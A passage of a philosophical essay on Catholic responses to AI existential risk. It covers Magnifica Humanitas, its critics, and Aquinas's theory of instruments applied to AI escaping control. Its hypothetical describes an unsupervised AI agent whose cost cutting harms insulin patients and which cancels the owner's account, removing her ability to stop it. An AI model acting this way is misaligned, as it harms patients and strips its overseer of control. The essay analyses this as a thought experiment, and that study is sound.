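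The second book, the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture's *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains both a reassurance and several warnings. In the fourth chapter, the group argues that an AI cannot have true agency. It compares AI systems to the inanimate bodies that, according to Aquinas, act for an end without knowing it. On the group's account, an AI cannot refuse its task or choose another one: "The ends are never at stake, only the means." Drawing on the AI critics Gary Marcus and Erik Larson, the group adds that current systems lack models of cause and effect and cannot form a hypothesis to explain new evidence. It concludes that machine agency "will remain subservient to our goals" until somebody finds a way to build in frameworks for this kind of reasoning.

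That conclusion, like Fowler's reassurance, rests partly on a forecast about engineering that events could refute. The philosophical part of the chapter is less reassuring than the group makes it sound. If the ends are never at stake for a machine, it will not question a badly chosen end, as a person can when their orders turn out to be disastrous.

The group comes close to saying this later in the chapter. Aquinas held that human goods are too varied for instinct to deal with, and the group infers that optimising for just one of them can be "downright dangerous, especially if powerful AI systems are involved". It cites Peter Eckersley's paper on why an AGI should not have a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome on a single scale. But the group soon returns to human relationships and the mistake of treating love as something to maximise.

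Loss of control appears by name at the end of the seventh chapter, on the accelerating pace of life. The group recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs bought and sold faster than traders on the floor could follow. It then mentions a fear from science fiction, "now echoed by numerous scientists", that people might lose their agency to an AGI or a superintelligent computer. The group wants such machines to stay under human control even if their powers exceed ours, and proposes making them operate, at some level, at human speed so that people can keep interacting with them. This would have helped in 2010, but a slow system could still mislead the people watching it.

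In the eighth chapter, on the future, the group says that Catholics should be "careful of the existential threats posed by AI", and a footnote cites the same sentence from *Laudato Si'* that Green used ten years earlier. The group goes on to ask whether people will still be able to make decisions, giving as examples self-driving vehicles, automated grading, people who let AI write for them and brain implants that could suppress an urge to overeat. It fears that people who rely on AI as a caretaker will become "infants of neglectful parents". Near the end, the group says it shares the transhumanists' concern about "serious existential threats", and in the next paragraph it turns to how Christian hope differs from their optimism.

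Bishop Paul Tighe, the dicastery's secretary, has similar priorities in his preface, which lists manipulation, government by algorithm, lost skills and the pace of life. The group thus accepts that AI could threaten humanity's existence but says very little about the possibility. Its denial of machine agency does not explain why, since the group accepts the threat while holding that view. The 2024 introduction suggests instead that the group simply wanted to write about harms it could already see.

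### Machines that escape and people who abdicate

Only one of the reasons these writers give is specifically about an AI that escapes, and it is that nobody may be able to control it. Benanti, Green and the appeal all give this reason. Green's particular concern, the duty to future generations, applies equally to an engineered plague or a nuclear war. It explains why extinction would matter but not how it might happen.

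When these writers say that AI could take away human agency, they usually mean that people will give it up. The research group's neglected infants lose the power of judgement because they stop using it, not because anything takes it from them. The same is true of the parole board that came to depend on a risk score.

The charge of idolatry concerns only how people treat AI. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, describes AI as a possible idol, "a tool that promises comprehensive control" while hiding whatever it cannot measure. Catholic Outlook finds a religious character in Silicon Valley, where believers await superintelligence and practise a kind of asceticism by optimizing their daily habits. In the Psalms, idols have mouths but cannot speak, and their only power comes from their worshippers. The comparison therefore fits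 well with the denial that AI understands, because the emptier the machine is, the more foolish it is to worship it. But it is a poor guide to a system that can write software and use the internet, because such a system can do things whether or not anyone believes in it.

The difference would matter if engineers could prove that a superintelligence would always obey. Benanti's first condition would then be met, and Green would have one less route to extinction to worry about. The objections from agency and idolatry would remain and might grow stronger, because people would trust an obedient machine with more. Someone who held only those two objections would have little reason to care whether people could shut the machine down.

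### William Jones and the comparison with human cloning

Jones, who works in the Future of Life Institute's Futures programme, wrote in Compact in 2026, shortly before Leo's encyclical appeared. He praised the Vatican's work on AI but thought it had "placed little emphasis on the catastrophic risks" of the corporate race to replace human beings. He understood its hesitation, since superintelligence is a contested idea and the Vatican would not want later developments to prove it wrong. He also admitted that religious leaders cannot supply technical definitions or forecasts.

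Jones argued that they can help to make something unthinkable. Around the turn of the millennium, the Church and many other institutions decided early that human cloning was unacceptable. Vatican documents, campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements together produced a taboo that still largely restrains governments, entrepreneurs and scientists twenty years later. He thinks something similar "could, and should, be achieved with superintelligence".

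The precedent is encouraging in one way, because scientists who could perhaps have cloned a child did not, even though the international statements were not binding.

But the Church regards cloning a child as wrong in itself, even if the method were perfectly safe, because it treats a human being as a product. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end once superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. A taboo needs a more permanent reason. Jones seems to have one, since he wants the Church to denounce "the evil of the transhumanist vision" and accuses AI's leaders of proposing to save humanity "by usurping it". His taboo would therefore depend mainly on the objection about human agency, and people who fear only an uncontrollable machine might abandon the taboo once a company persuaded them that it could control its machine.

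It would also be harder to tell when someone had broken the taboo. A cloned baby would be unmistakable, whereas a company can train a new model and learn only afterwards what it can do. Jones could answer that the taboo should apply to the aim of building superintelligence, which several companies openly say they have. But those companies might then stop using the word and continue the work.

The Church also opposed cloning human embryos for research, but with much less success than it had against reproductive cloning. Britain and several other countries allow research cloning under licence, because scientists hoped it would lead to new treatments. The taboo held against reproductive cloning, which few people wanted. Superintelligence is more like research cloning, since its developers promise cures and expect very large profits.

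## The charge that denying machine thought hides the danger

When Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, several people who follow AI closely complained that he had missed the main danger. John-Clark Levin, who has discussed AI with Church officials in Rome since 2025, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* that the encyclical mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Some critics blamed paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI systems understand what they produce.

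### Mowshowitz and Ball on paragraph 99

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTMH*, went through the encyclical paragraph by paragraph for his newsletter on AI. He praised paragraph 98, where Leo says that even the designers of these systems have only a limited understanding of how they work. But he thinks that paragraph 99 permanently excludes AI, "mostly without argument", both from the beings that deserve moral concern and from "the group of minds that we have to model as minds". This implies that AI is a mere tool, he argues, and lets Leo avoid "the need to discuss any of the problems surrounding existential risk", leaving only relatively mundane dangers to consider. He finds that Leo never addresses what happens when AI is much smarter than people.

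"Permanently" is Mowshowitz's interpretation of Leo. Leo writes in the present tense, and in paragraph 98 he warns that anything said about AI may quickly become outdated. A Thomist would accept "permanently", because the argument from matter applies to every possible computer, but Leo does not use that argument.

Paragraph 107 is better evidence for the critics. Leo describes alignment as "the moralization of machines" and says it is not enough if a few people decide what the morality is, because those who control AI will then impose their own moral vision. He assumes that they can, though nine paragraphs earlier he had said that the systems' inner workings are largely unknown. Developers cannot yet reliably give a system the values they choose, and much alignment research tries to solve this problem.

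Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, accused Leo of avoiding the problem, calling the encyclical's position an "axiomatic denial of AI cognition" and "a punt of the highest order". In another post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball said he did not want the pope to "ensoul" AI or acknowledge that it has feelings. He wanted the Church to consider how people should act once they are no longer "the smartest entities on the planet", by a definition of "smart" that many reasonable people would accept.

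Ball's two comments suggest different charges. The stronger charge is that AI systems do think, so the denial is false and misleads anyone who believes it. The weaker charge is that the denial may be true, but people who hear it stop asking what the systems can do.

### What Olah said at the presentation

Both critics cite Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research into the internal structure of the company's AI models and spoke at the presentation. Anthropic published his remarks in full as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (Olah, 2026).

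Olah agreed with Leo that AI systems are grown and remain "in important ways mysterious even to those of us who train them". He also agreed that AI companies need outside critics. He said that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He shared Leo's concern for the poor and for workers whom AI may displace, and added that nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains between rich countries and the rest.

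He listed the nature of AI models among three questions that call for discernment. He said his team had found "evidence of introspection" and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but added that he did not know what this meant. His account is in some tension with Leo's statement that these systems do not feel joy or pain, though he did not mention paragraph 99 or say that Leo was wrong about anything.

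Ball thought Olah had flatly contradicted the encyclical. Mowshowitz first wrote that Olah "points out" Leo's mistake, but later in the same post he accepted that the two positions do not have to conflict. His later judgement is better, because an internal state functionally mirrors fear if it plays part of the role that fear plays in a person, for instance by becoming active in response to a threat and making avoidance more likely. That can be true whether or not the system feels anything, a question Olah left open. The Catholic philosopher Joshua Hochschild, in National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, also concludes that Olah was "not directly contradicting" Leo.

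Olah's other two questions were about the global poor and what it would mean for people to flourish alongside AI. He said outsiders should insist on safety, but he did not mention loss of control or extinction either. He does not deny that AI systems might have minds, so such a denial cannot explain the omission. It was probably because he was a guest at someone else's ceremony. Leo, too, may have had reasons for his silence unrelated to paragraph 99.

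### Whether it matters if the denial is false

Mowshowitz's remark about minds that "we have to model as minds" suggests how wrongly denying that AI thinks could do harm. People predict one another by asking what the other person knows and wants. If an AI system has knowledge and aims, and its operators refuse to ask about them, they will expect it to behave like a simple tool and its behavior will surprise them.

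But people can use this method without believing that the thing has a mind. Chess players say that a program wants to exchange queens, and prepare for it. Suppose two engineers have to secure a closed environment for testing an AI agent. One believes the agent understands its situation. The other, a Thomist, believes it understands nothing but expects it to act as though it were looking for a way out. They will take much the same precautions. A third engineer, who thinks the agent could never find a way out because it understands nothing, will take fewer, which is a mistake whether or not the agent understands.

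For someone worried about loss of control, then, whether the denial that machines think is true matters much less than what people infer from it. Its truth does matter to whether people can wrong an AI system, and Mowshowitz also complains that Leo dismissed that possibility without considering it.

The weak version is therefore the more serious charge. The commenter in Transformer who disliked Benanti's talk of a divine spark worried that people would assume AI could never be "creative enough to present certain sorts of dangers", and wanted a strong technical argument before ruling anything out. Fowler makes almost exactly this assumption when he lists creative problem-solving among the things machines will never do.

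Levin has the same worry, though he thinks Leo is right about today's models in the narrow theological sense Leo intends. According to Levin, Leo uses words such as "imitate" and "understand" with assumptions about the soul that ordinary speakers don't make. Levin says an average person who hears that AI cannot understand will infer that it "can't do dangerous things that in humans require deep understanding".

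This charge is a claim about how people reason, and there is little evidence for it. Fowler does reason this way, and the same reasoning appears in the article on the Syro-Malabar church's website. National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* quotes five Catholics on the encyclical, most of whom work on AI or its ethics. They discuss addictive platforms, badly paid data workers, transhumanism and who decides a system's values. The law professor Paolo Carozza calls the encyclical "a very hopeful document, not a doomsaying one". None of the five mentions losing control of AI, but they were commenting on a text that hardly raises the subject, and a journalist chose which of their remarks to print.

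Benanti and Augros deny that machines have souls and still ask what machines might do. So does Carlo Martinucci, a Roman Catholic whom Mowshowitz quotes. He puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and advises readers not to overlook paragraph 98 while everyone else argues about paragraph 99. Denying that machines think evidently need not lead someone to discount the danger, but a handful of authors is too few to show how many ordinary Catholics discount it for that reason. A researcher could find out by showing paragraph 99 to half the members of some parishes and then asking all of them what AI might become able to do.

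Leo's denial that AI can think does not by itself explain his silence on existential risk, contrary to the critics' account. Sixteen months before his encyclical, two Vatican departments made the same denial in *Antiqua et Nova* but warned of existential risk. Levin noticed the difference, and so did Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong*, which criticizes the encyclical and calls its language "soft in comparison" with the earlier note and with Benanti's article.

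Mowshowitz can reply that, on his account, the denial only removed the need to discuss existential risk, which would have allowed Leo to stay silent without forcing him to. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Leo did not discuss the risk when the dicasteries had. The reason may be who drafted the encyclical or what the Vatican wanted from it.

### Catholic replies

The chip analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter mainly about China and technology, is a Catholic who replied to Ball that paragraph 99 does not evade the question, because it states clearly what the Church believes about the human person. That answers the charge of evasion, but Ball also called the denial axiomatic, and Hochschild largely agrees with him about that. Leo gives no arguments in paragraph 99. Hochschild lists three that Leo could have used: the doctrine that God creates each human soul directly, the philosophical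 argument that the mind grasps universals, and the common-sense observation that a thermostat does not feel warm. He thinks the first two would have clashed with the encyclical's tone, and that the third no longer persuades people in Silicon Valley.

Hochschild nevertheless thinks that Leo "has forced, rather than foreclosed, a conversation" about the nature of intelligence. That may be so, but philosophers could have that conversation for years without asking whether anyone can stop a particular AI system.

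At the same presentation, Cardinal Michael Czerny made the official position sound less axiomatic. In *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny* (2026), he asked whether, and in what sense, one can speak of "consciousness or conscience" in the most advanced systems, and answered that the question "remains open to various interpretations". He used both English words because the Italian *coscienza* covers both. A cardinal's address does not modify an encyclical, but it suggests that people close to the text consider the question open.

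Other Catholics reply that the denial is about dignity and responsibility, not what AI can do. Jesuits Africa says that the distinction between human and artificial intelligence matters because it shapes how society "assigns responsibility, and safeguards human dignity". Tim Hwang, of the Institute for Christian Machine Intelligence, told ChinaTalk that critics "snap to capability, and that's not what's at stake". He distinguished a "lowercase" understanding, which many things can have, from an "uppercase" one that Christians by definition attribute only to human beings.

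Hwang recommends using Aquinas to distinguish capability from understanding. He cites Aquinas's idea of *species*, the forms by which a knower takes in what it knows, and says that plants, animals and humans share them. But Aquinas did not think that plants know anything, and Thomists deny that machines even have sensation, so the idea helps Hwang less than he supposes. His argument does not need this idea, since Feser draws the same distinction by saying only that a simulation can keep improving without becoming the real thing.

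This reply answers the strong version of the charge, but anyone who makes it must accept much of the weak one. If paragraph 99 is not about capability, readers need to know that. Leo could have answered Levin's worry without compromising doctrine by adding a sentence saying that a machine may do great harm without understanding anything.

Defenders can point out that Leo grants AI considerable powers, writing that it often surpasses human intelligence "in speed and computational capacity". But a reader could accept this and still doubt that AI can plan or deceive, since a pocket calculator also surpasses people at arithmetic. Leo adds that "this power remains entirely tied to data processing". Taken literally, this excludes very little, because breaking into a website is also data processing, but many readers will probably read it as a limit on what AI can do.

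His admission of ignorance in paragraph 98 is a stronger defence. Someone who does not know how a system works cannot say what it will never do, and nothing in paragraph 99 removes that reason for caution. OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas a call for moral wisdom in the age of AI* reports a related worry from one of the cardinals at the presentation, who said that AI's power is growing so fast that people's consciences and institutions may be unable to guide it.

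In paragraph 98, Leo proposes more scientific research and "moral and spiritual discernment", but neither remedy specifies what a company should do with a system it does not yet understand. Elsewhere he defends slower adoption of AI as responsible care for humanity, and in paragraph 107 he wants politics to slow things down so that communities can take part in decisions. A slower pace could also give engineers time to test whether they can control a system, although Leo does not recommend it for that reason.

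### Secular sceptics

Ball also thought the encyclical's core came from Western universities and campaign groups, where in his caricature people say AI "doesn't really think" but is racist. Another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes had hoped for Thomist philosophy and found "Catholic-flavored Gebru" instead. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that the Church had probably denied machine thought first and the academics had followed.

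*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors, describes a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly for fear of losing control of them. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that the real harms come from people and companies already using AI, and that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from those harms. Their position closely resembles that of Catholics who think the whole danger comes from AI's users, although Gebru has never argued from Aquinas.

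The philosopher John Searle came even closer to the five-step inference. He was not religious, and believed that brains produce consciousness much as stomachs digest food. Reviewing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, he argued that a computer has no consciousness and therefore no real motives, so people need not fear that it will rise up and kill them of its own accord. Costa's argument is similar but relies on an immaterial intellect instead of biology.

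Some secular writers dismiss the fear on other grounds. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answers a proposed international ban by saying that nobody can ban something that does not exist, and it traces the idea of runaway machines to science fiction. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the philosopher Edward Harcourt defends human uniqueness and says it needs no theological foundation.

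So people can deny that machines understand, and set aside the risk of losing control of them, without being Thomists or even Christians. This counts against blaming Thomism in particular, but the denial may still lead people to discount the risk. Searle reasoned that machines pose no such danger because they have no minds, as one would expect if the weak version of the charge is right. Gebru and her colleagues did not need that inference, because they were arguing about present harms and who is responsible for them. They might have set aside the risk of extinction even if they had thought that language models understood language.

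Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued that AI systems are not conscious and that people should not build them to seem so. His denial of consciousness is narrower than the Thomist denial of understanding, but he does not treat it as reassurance about what an autonomous system might do. In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he writes that AI has passed an inflection point on the way to exceeding human performance at every task.

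## Whether a mindless instrument can escape its user, in Aquinas's terms

When Catholic writers call AI an instrument, they usually mean that whoever uses it decides what it does. Aquinas meant something more exact. He needed a theory of instruments to explain how God acts through water, seed and other created things, and he illustrated it with axes, arrows and clocks. On his principles, whether a mindless machine could escape its user depends on what an instrument contributes to its work and how long the user has to keep moving it.

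### The two actions of an axe

Aquinas defines an instrumental cause when he asks how baptism, a washing with water, can cause grace, which he understands as a share in God's own nature. He distinguishes it from a principal cause in *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace*, in the translation hosted by CCEL, an online library of Christian classics. A principal cause works "by the power of its form" and makes something like itself, as fire, being hot, heats a pan. An instrumental cause works only because a principal cause moves it, and the result resembles the principal cause. For example, a couch shaped with an axe resembles the design in the carpenter's mind, not the axe.

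Some theologians held that the sacraments do nothing themselves and that God simply gives grace when people receive them. They compared a sacrament to a lead coin whose bearer receives a hundred pounds because the king has ordered it. Aquinas objects that such a coin is only a sign, whereas an instrument does some of the work. He says an axe has a proper action, cutting, which comes from its sharpness, and an instrumental action, making a couch, which it performs because a carpenter guides it. Both happen in the same stroke, "for it is by cutting that it makes a couch".

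In an earlier passage, on whether God could create things through a creature, Aquinas argues that an instrument that contributed nothing of its own would be useless, and nobody would need a particular tool for a particular job. A saw produces the form of a bench by cutting wood, which it does "by the property of its own form" (CCEL translation). *Agir en vertu d'un autre* (2022), a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a French book on Aquinas's theory, gives the example of someone moving a stone with a stick. The stick seems to contribute something to the movement, but not enough to be called its cause. Aquinas's mature answer is that the whole effect belongs to both the user and the instrument, in different ways. The carpenter and the saw each make the whole bench, the carpenter by planning and guiding the work and the saw by cutting.

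People who call AI "just a tool" are thinking of the instrumental action, which depends on the user's purpose. The proper action is at least as important for control, because it comes from the instrument's own form and stays the same whatever the user intends. An axe, for example, cuts a leg as readily as a log. The proper action of a language model is to turn one piece of text into another according to billions of numbers fixed in training. Someone who asks it for a polite letter supplies the purpose, but the model can serve it only by doing what those numbers make it do. A carpenter knows exactly what a saw does to wood, but nobody knows a language model that well, as Leo XIV acknowledges in his encyclical.

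### Things that act for an end they do not know

Aquinas holds that things without minds act for ends. His fifth argument for the existence of God, quoted in Weigel's (2024) *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, starts from natural bodies that lack intelligence yet act "always, or usually, in the same manner" and so reach what is best for them. He concludes that something intelligent must direct them, as an archer directs an arrow. He adds in *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence* that a thing can have an end whether or not it knows the end. The target is the end for both the archer and the arrow's flight. A Thomist can therefore say that a machine has a goal without conceding that it wants anything.

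Aquinas comes closest to the subject of computers in his remarks on clocks. In New Advent's *Question 13. Choice*, he asks whether animals choose, and an imagined objector describes a hound chasing a stag to a three-way fork. Finding no scent on the first two roads, the hound runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons or chooses. He says that when reason moves a thing, the order of that reason shows in the thing's movement, even if the thing has no reason of its own. His examples are an arrow and "clocks and all engines put together by the art of man". He holds that natural things, including hounds, are related to God's art in the same way that clocks are related to human art.

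Aquinas thus accepts that something can behave as if it had worked out an answer when it has not, and still succeed, as the hound does when it finds the stag. Anyone who accepts his explanation of the hound has no reason to expect a machine to fail at a task merely because people do that task by reasoning.

Aquinas also argues that all animals of one nature act in the same way, which he takes as evidence that they do not choose. The same chatbot, by contrast, can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A Thomist can deny that this variety shows choice, on the grounds that it comes from random numbers that developers feed into the process and that rolls of dice vary too.

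### Chance, defects and strong fires

Aquinas thinks that what a person sets in motion can turn out differently from what that person intended. In his treatment of providence, in the translation at CCEL, he says that an effect that "escapes the order of a particular cause" happens by chance with respect to that cause. For example, a master sends two servants to the same place without telling either about the other. The servants think they have met by chance, but the master planned the meeting. Only God's providence covers every effect, so any human plan can have unplanned results.

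This draws on an older point of physics. In another translation at CCEL, Aquinas says that a thing escapes one particular cause only because another intervenes, as water stops wood from burning. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* (translated as *Of God and His Creatures*), he describes a man who goes to market to buy something and meets someone who owes him money. Each had his own reasons for being there, and neither had planned the meeting. Aquinas can therefore speak of an effect "escaping" without supposing that anything tried to escape.

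An action can also fail because the principal agent or the instrument is defective, as Aquinas says in question 49 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, where he asks whether good can cause evil. A small child walks badly because he lacks strength. A lame man has the strength but not a sound leg, and an engineer would call that defect in the instrument a malfunction.

In the same question Aquinas describes harm that comes from no defect. He thought that fire turns air or water into fire and so destroys them. Fire tends only to spread its own form, not to destroy as such, but the stronger it is, the more completely it destroys. This is the most important of his examples for someone worried about AI, because the harm grows with the agent's power and requires neither malice nor a fault.

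### The case that an instrument cannot escape

A Thomist can make a good argument from the definition of an instrument that AI cannot escape human control. An instrument acts as an instrument only while a principal cause moves it. When the carpenter puts the axe down, it stops making the couch. It is still sharp and may injure someone who trips over it, but nobody would say it had escaped from the carpenter.

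To escape in any alarming sense, an instrument would have to carry out a series of steps towards some end after its user had stopped directing it. But an instrument gets the ordering of its steps towards an end from its user. The user need not move it by hand, since a king moves a servant by giving a command, but must still direct it in some way. If an AI system received no purpose from anyone, the argument goes, it would have only its proper action, turning text into text, which would serve no further end. Any harm it did would come from the person directing it, from a defect, or from chance, rather than from the machine working against its user.

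The argument is sound for an axe, but it depends on the premise that a principal cause cannot move an instrument it can no longer direct, and Aquinas thought it could.

### Seed after it has left the parent

Aquinas's counterexample comes from obsolete biology. He believed that a father's seed, with some help from the heavenly bodies, shapes matter that the mother supplies. In question 118 of the *Summa Theologiae*, he asks how this process can give an animal's offspring the power to sense. He answers that the seed "derives a certain active force from the soul of the generator", as an instrument derives its power to move things from the principal agent. In his view, the seed does not contain the parent's soul or a part of it, just as an axe or a saw does not contain the form of a bed but has a movement towards that form.

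An axe shapes a bed only while someone holds it, whereas seed does its work after it has left the parent's body. In one of his disputed questions (written versions of university debates), Aquinas considers the objection that seed cannot do this, because an instrument moves something only when it is itself being moved, and the mover and the thing moved must be together. Aquinas replies that they must be together when the movement begins, but not throughout. An archer is still moving the arrow as long as it keeps the force of the shot.

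Another objection in the same debate compares seed to a severed limb, which no longer obeys the animal it came from. Aquinas grants that the parent cannot command the seed, because an animal's appetite commands only the body it is united to. But he says the seed acts through an energy that the parent passed to it and that remains in it after the separation.

Together these answers allow an instrument to be outside its user's control and still be an instrument in the strict sense. Suppose a child runs in front of the target after the archer has let go. On Aquinas's account the archer is still moving the arrow, but he cannot call it back. The seed is a more worrying example than the arrow, because it brings about a long and orderly sequence of changes that ends in a new animal, and the parent can do nothing to direct it.

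A defender of the argument from instruments can answer that seed does not escape the parent in any bad sense, since it produces exactly what the parent's nature is for. The defender can add that seed also stops acting. Aquinas says that its power ceases to exist when its work is done, because "the movement of an instrument ceases when once the effect has been produced". Both replies are correct about seed, but they depend on nature having arranged things well. A machine stops at the right point only if its makers have given it the right stopping point. A program told to keep a shop's prices below those of its competitors, for example, has no point at which its work is done.

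A different reply is that seed belongs to living things and a computer does not. The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a Vatican-sponsored group of scholars who argue that AI lacks true agency, cites Kant's distinction between a machine, which has only a force that moves things, and an organism, which has a formative force that organises its own materials. One might say that seed has formative force only because an organism produced it. That may well be true, but Aquinas explains how seed can act at a distance from the parent by comparing it with an arrow, which was never part of a living body. Seed and arrow both have a lasting power that someone or something else gave them, as does a computer program running on a server.

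The argument from instruments still supports the conclusion that an instrument cannot form its own purpose and set it against its user's. But control, as Bengio and colleagues use the word, includes the ability to stop something, and an archer loses that ability once he releases the arrow.

### An agent told to cut a firm's costs

Suppose a company delivers medicines to people who cannot leave their homes. Before going on holiday, the owner tells an AI agent to cut the company's costs by a tenth. She gives it access to the accounts, supplier contracts and delivery schedule, and leaves it to work unsupervised for ten days.

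The agent goes through the contracts and replaces an expensive courier that had refrigerated vans with a cheaper one. Insulin now spends two hot days in an ordinary van and loses its strength, and several patients become seriously ill. The agent has also cancelled every software account that nobody had used for a month, including the one from which the owner could have stopped it. When a nurse phones the owner, she tries to log in and cannot. By the time the company that runs the servers shuts the agent down the next morning, the agent has cancelled two more contracts.

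In Aquinas's terms, the owner is a principal cause and the agent is her instrument. She moves it by a command, as the king moves the servant, and she continues to move it while she is on the beach, as the archer does the arrow. The agent's proper action is to turn records and messages into further messages and instructions. Its instrumental action is to cut costs, which it does only by producing those messages and instructions. The developers who trained it to follow instructions are also causes of what it does. Aquinas allows for this, since he says that several agents can contribute to one result if one is ordered to another.

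The owner intended the savings, but it is harder to say whether she intended the change of courier. Someone who wills an end must will whatever means it requires, but she could have saved the money in many other ways. She willed the change only in the general sense that she had ordered savings and left the agent to find them. The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture quotes Amazon's description of an AI agent as software that performs "self-determined tasks to meet a predetermined goal", and comments that human beings have predetermined both the goal and the methods used to reach it. The owner did predetermine the goal, but nobody had predetermined the change of courier. She used an agent so that she wouldn't have to work out the methods herself.

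The patients' illness was accidental with respect to her intention. It escaped the order of her plan because, as Aquinas would expect, other causes intervened, namely the hot weather and the unrefrigerated van. But Aquinas says that chance events, like the meeting with the debtor, are rare, whereas heat spoils insulin every time. A pharmacist would therefore have predicted the illness from her instructions, even though she didn't intend it.

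It is also unclear whether the instrument was defective. If the developers meant the agent to protect patients, it was defective, like the lame man's leg. If they meant it only to carry out instructions within the law, it worked as intended, and the harm came from its capability, much as a strong fire does damage because it is strong. A less capable agent would have found fewer savings and might have left the courier alone.

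For a night, the owner also could not stop the agent, and nobody had intended that either. The agent cancelled her account because it cost money, not because it wanted to be free of her, and it went on acting as her instrument, for her purpose, when she could no longer direct it. This is not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense, because the server company could still shut the agent down. It would have come closer if the agent had been running on many computers with different owners.

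How much the owner is to blame is a question for moral theology, and the answer depends on what she could have foreseen. The distinction between principal and instrument shows only that the agent is not to blame. The first three steps of the five-step inference still hold in this case, but the owner meant no harm, and her instrument still did what she would have forbidden.

### Whether a trained system has only the ends its makers gave it

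In the cost-cutting case a person did assign the goal, as *Antiqua et Nova* says people always do, and Aquinas appears to agree. In *Question Twenty-Two* of his disputed questions on truth, he argues that when one thing directs another towards an end, the second is inclined to whatever the first intends, as an arrow goes to the target at which the archer aims. The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture similarly argues that a trained system's agency is limited by what its developers optimised it for, and by the algorithms, data and later training they chose.

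But in the same article Aquinas says that whoever directs a thing to an end must know the end. His main concern there is God, who made the natures of things and knows them completely. If God inclines a stone to fall, God must intend it to fall. The argument doesn't apply directly to a software company, because a company may unknowingly give a system an inclination. The agent that learned to go to the coin's old location is an example of a system with an unintended inclination.

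Thomists could count anything that training happens to produce in that agent as assigned, including tendencies that would horrify the trainers. Or they could say that God directs the agent, through the physical natures of its parts, to an end that no human intended. Aquinas does teach that all of material nature is God's instrument. This may console a believer, but God's providence can still include results that no human planned.

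Perhaps the most natural answer is that going to the old location isn't an end, just as a clock that loses five minutes a day isn't aiming to be late. But Aquinas recognises ends partly by regularity, and the agent goes to its spot as reliably as an arrow flies. A Thomist can reply that a regular failure is still a failure to do what the maker wanted. I think that reply works for both the clock and the agent, but it makes the claim that AI has only assigned ends true by definition, because no unassigned tendency will count as an end. The claim then no longer helps anyone predict what a system will do.

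*Question Twenty-Two* also distinguishes two ways of directing a thing, and the distinction bears on trained systems. One can merely drive the thing, as an archer drives an arrow, or give it a form that makes the inclination its own, as God gives the stone its heaviness. The arrow contributes nothing, and Aquinas calls its movement violent. Natural things cooperate with whatever directs them, and so they "are not merely led to their due ends". In comparing AI to Aquinas's inanimate natural bodies, the group therefore concedes more than it may have meant to, because in Aquinas those bodies, like the stone, have inclinations of their own.

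A trained model seems to have something of both. Training leaves a lasting pattern of numbers in it that shapes what it does in situations nobody considered. Copying the numbers to another computer copies these tendencies too. But a stone's heaviness belongs to its nature, and Thomists usually deny that an artefact has a nature. Aristotle reported the argument that if someone buried a wooden bed and it sprouted, wood would come up and not another bed, because the bed's shape is only something a carpenter imposed. Augros, for whom a machine is only a collection of parts, would say the same of a pattern of numbers in silicon.

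That is a good reason to deny that the model is a natural thing with an inclination in the full sense, but it does not make the pattern any less lasting. A clock has no nature either, and its spring keeps driving the hands after the clockmaker dies.

Leo says that AI is "cultivated" rather than built, which raises the question of how much of the result is the makers' work. Aquinas compares two kinds of skilled work. A builder's skill alone puts the form of a house into the materials. A doctor's skill may only help a sick body that is already healing itself, acting "not as principal agent, but as helping the principal agent" (New Advent translation). A farmer's skill likewise helps wheat that grows on its own.

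Training an AI system is closer to building than Leo's word suggests. If it were cultivation in this sense, something inside the system would be the principal cause of what it became, and its developers would only help. A Thomist should reject that, because wheat has a nature that makes it grow, but the numbers in an untrained model have no tendency to arrange themselves. An outside procedure has to adjust every one of them.

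Yet training a model is not much like building a house. Aquinas identifies a principal cause by the effect's likeness to the form it came from. A builder has the house in mind before it exists, whereas no developer has the finished network in mind. The Underground Thomist, a blog that answers readers' questions about Aquinas, explains that by "artificial things" Aquinas means the results of a finite being's planning and deliberation. A beaver's dam does not count, because the beaver does not deliberate. Developers plan the data, the scoring and the procedure, but nobody deliberates about the resulting arrangement of numbers. The developers are plainly the principal causes of a system that scores well, but it is much less clear that they are the principal causes, in Aquinas's strict sense, of everything else this arrangement makes the system do.

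Recent scholarship on Aquinas offers some help here, although most of it is about God and nature, not software. Frost (2022), in *Efficient Causes Which Act through Another Cause’s Power*, explains that Aquinas recognises two ways of acting through another's power. A thing may be an instrument, which a principal cause uses for that cause's own end, or a secondary cause. Fire heating a pan is a secondary cause, since God keeps the fire in existence but it heats by its own form. A Thomist might say that a trained model is an instrument with respect to what its user asks for, but resembles a secondary cause with respect to the tendencies left by its training, which operate whatever the user asks. The resemblance would be loose, for the reasons Augros gives, but it would be more accurate than comparing the model to an axe, whose user already knows its one relevant tendency.

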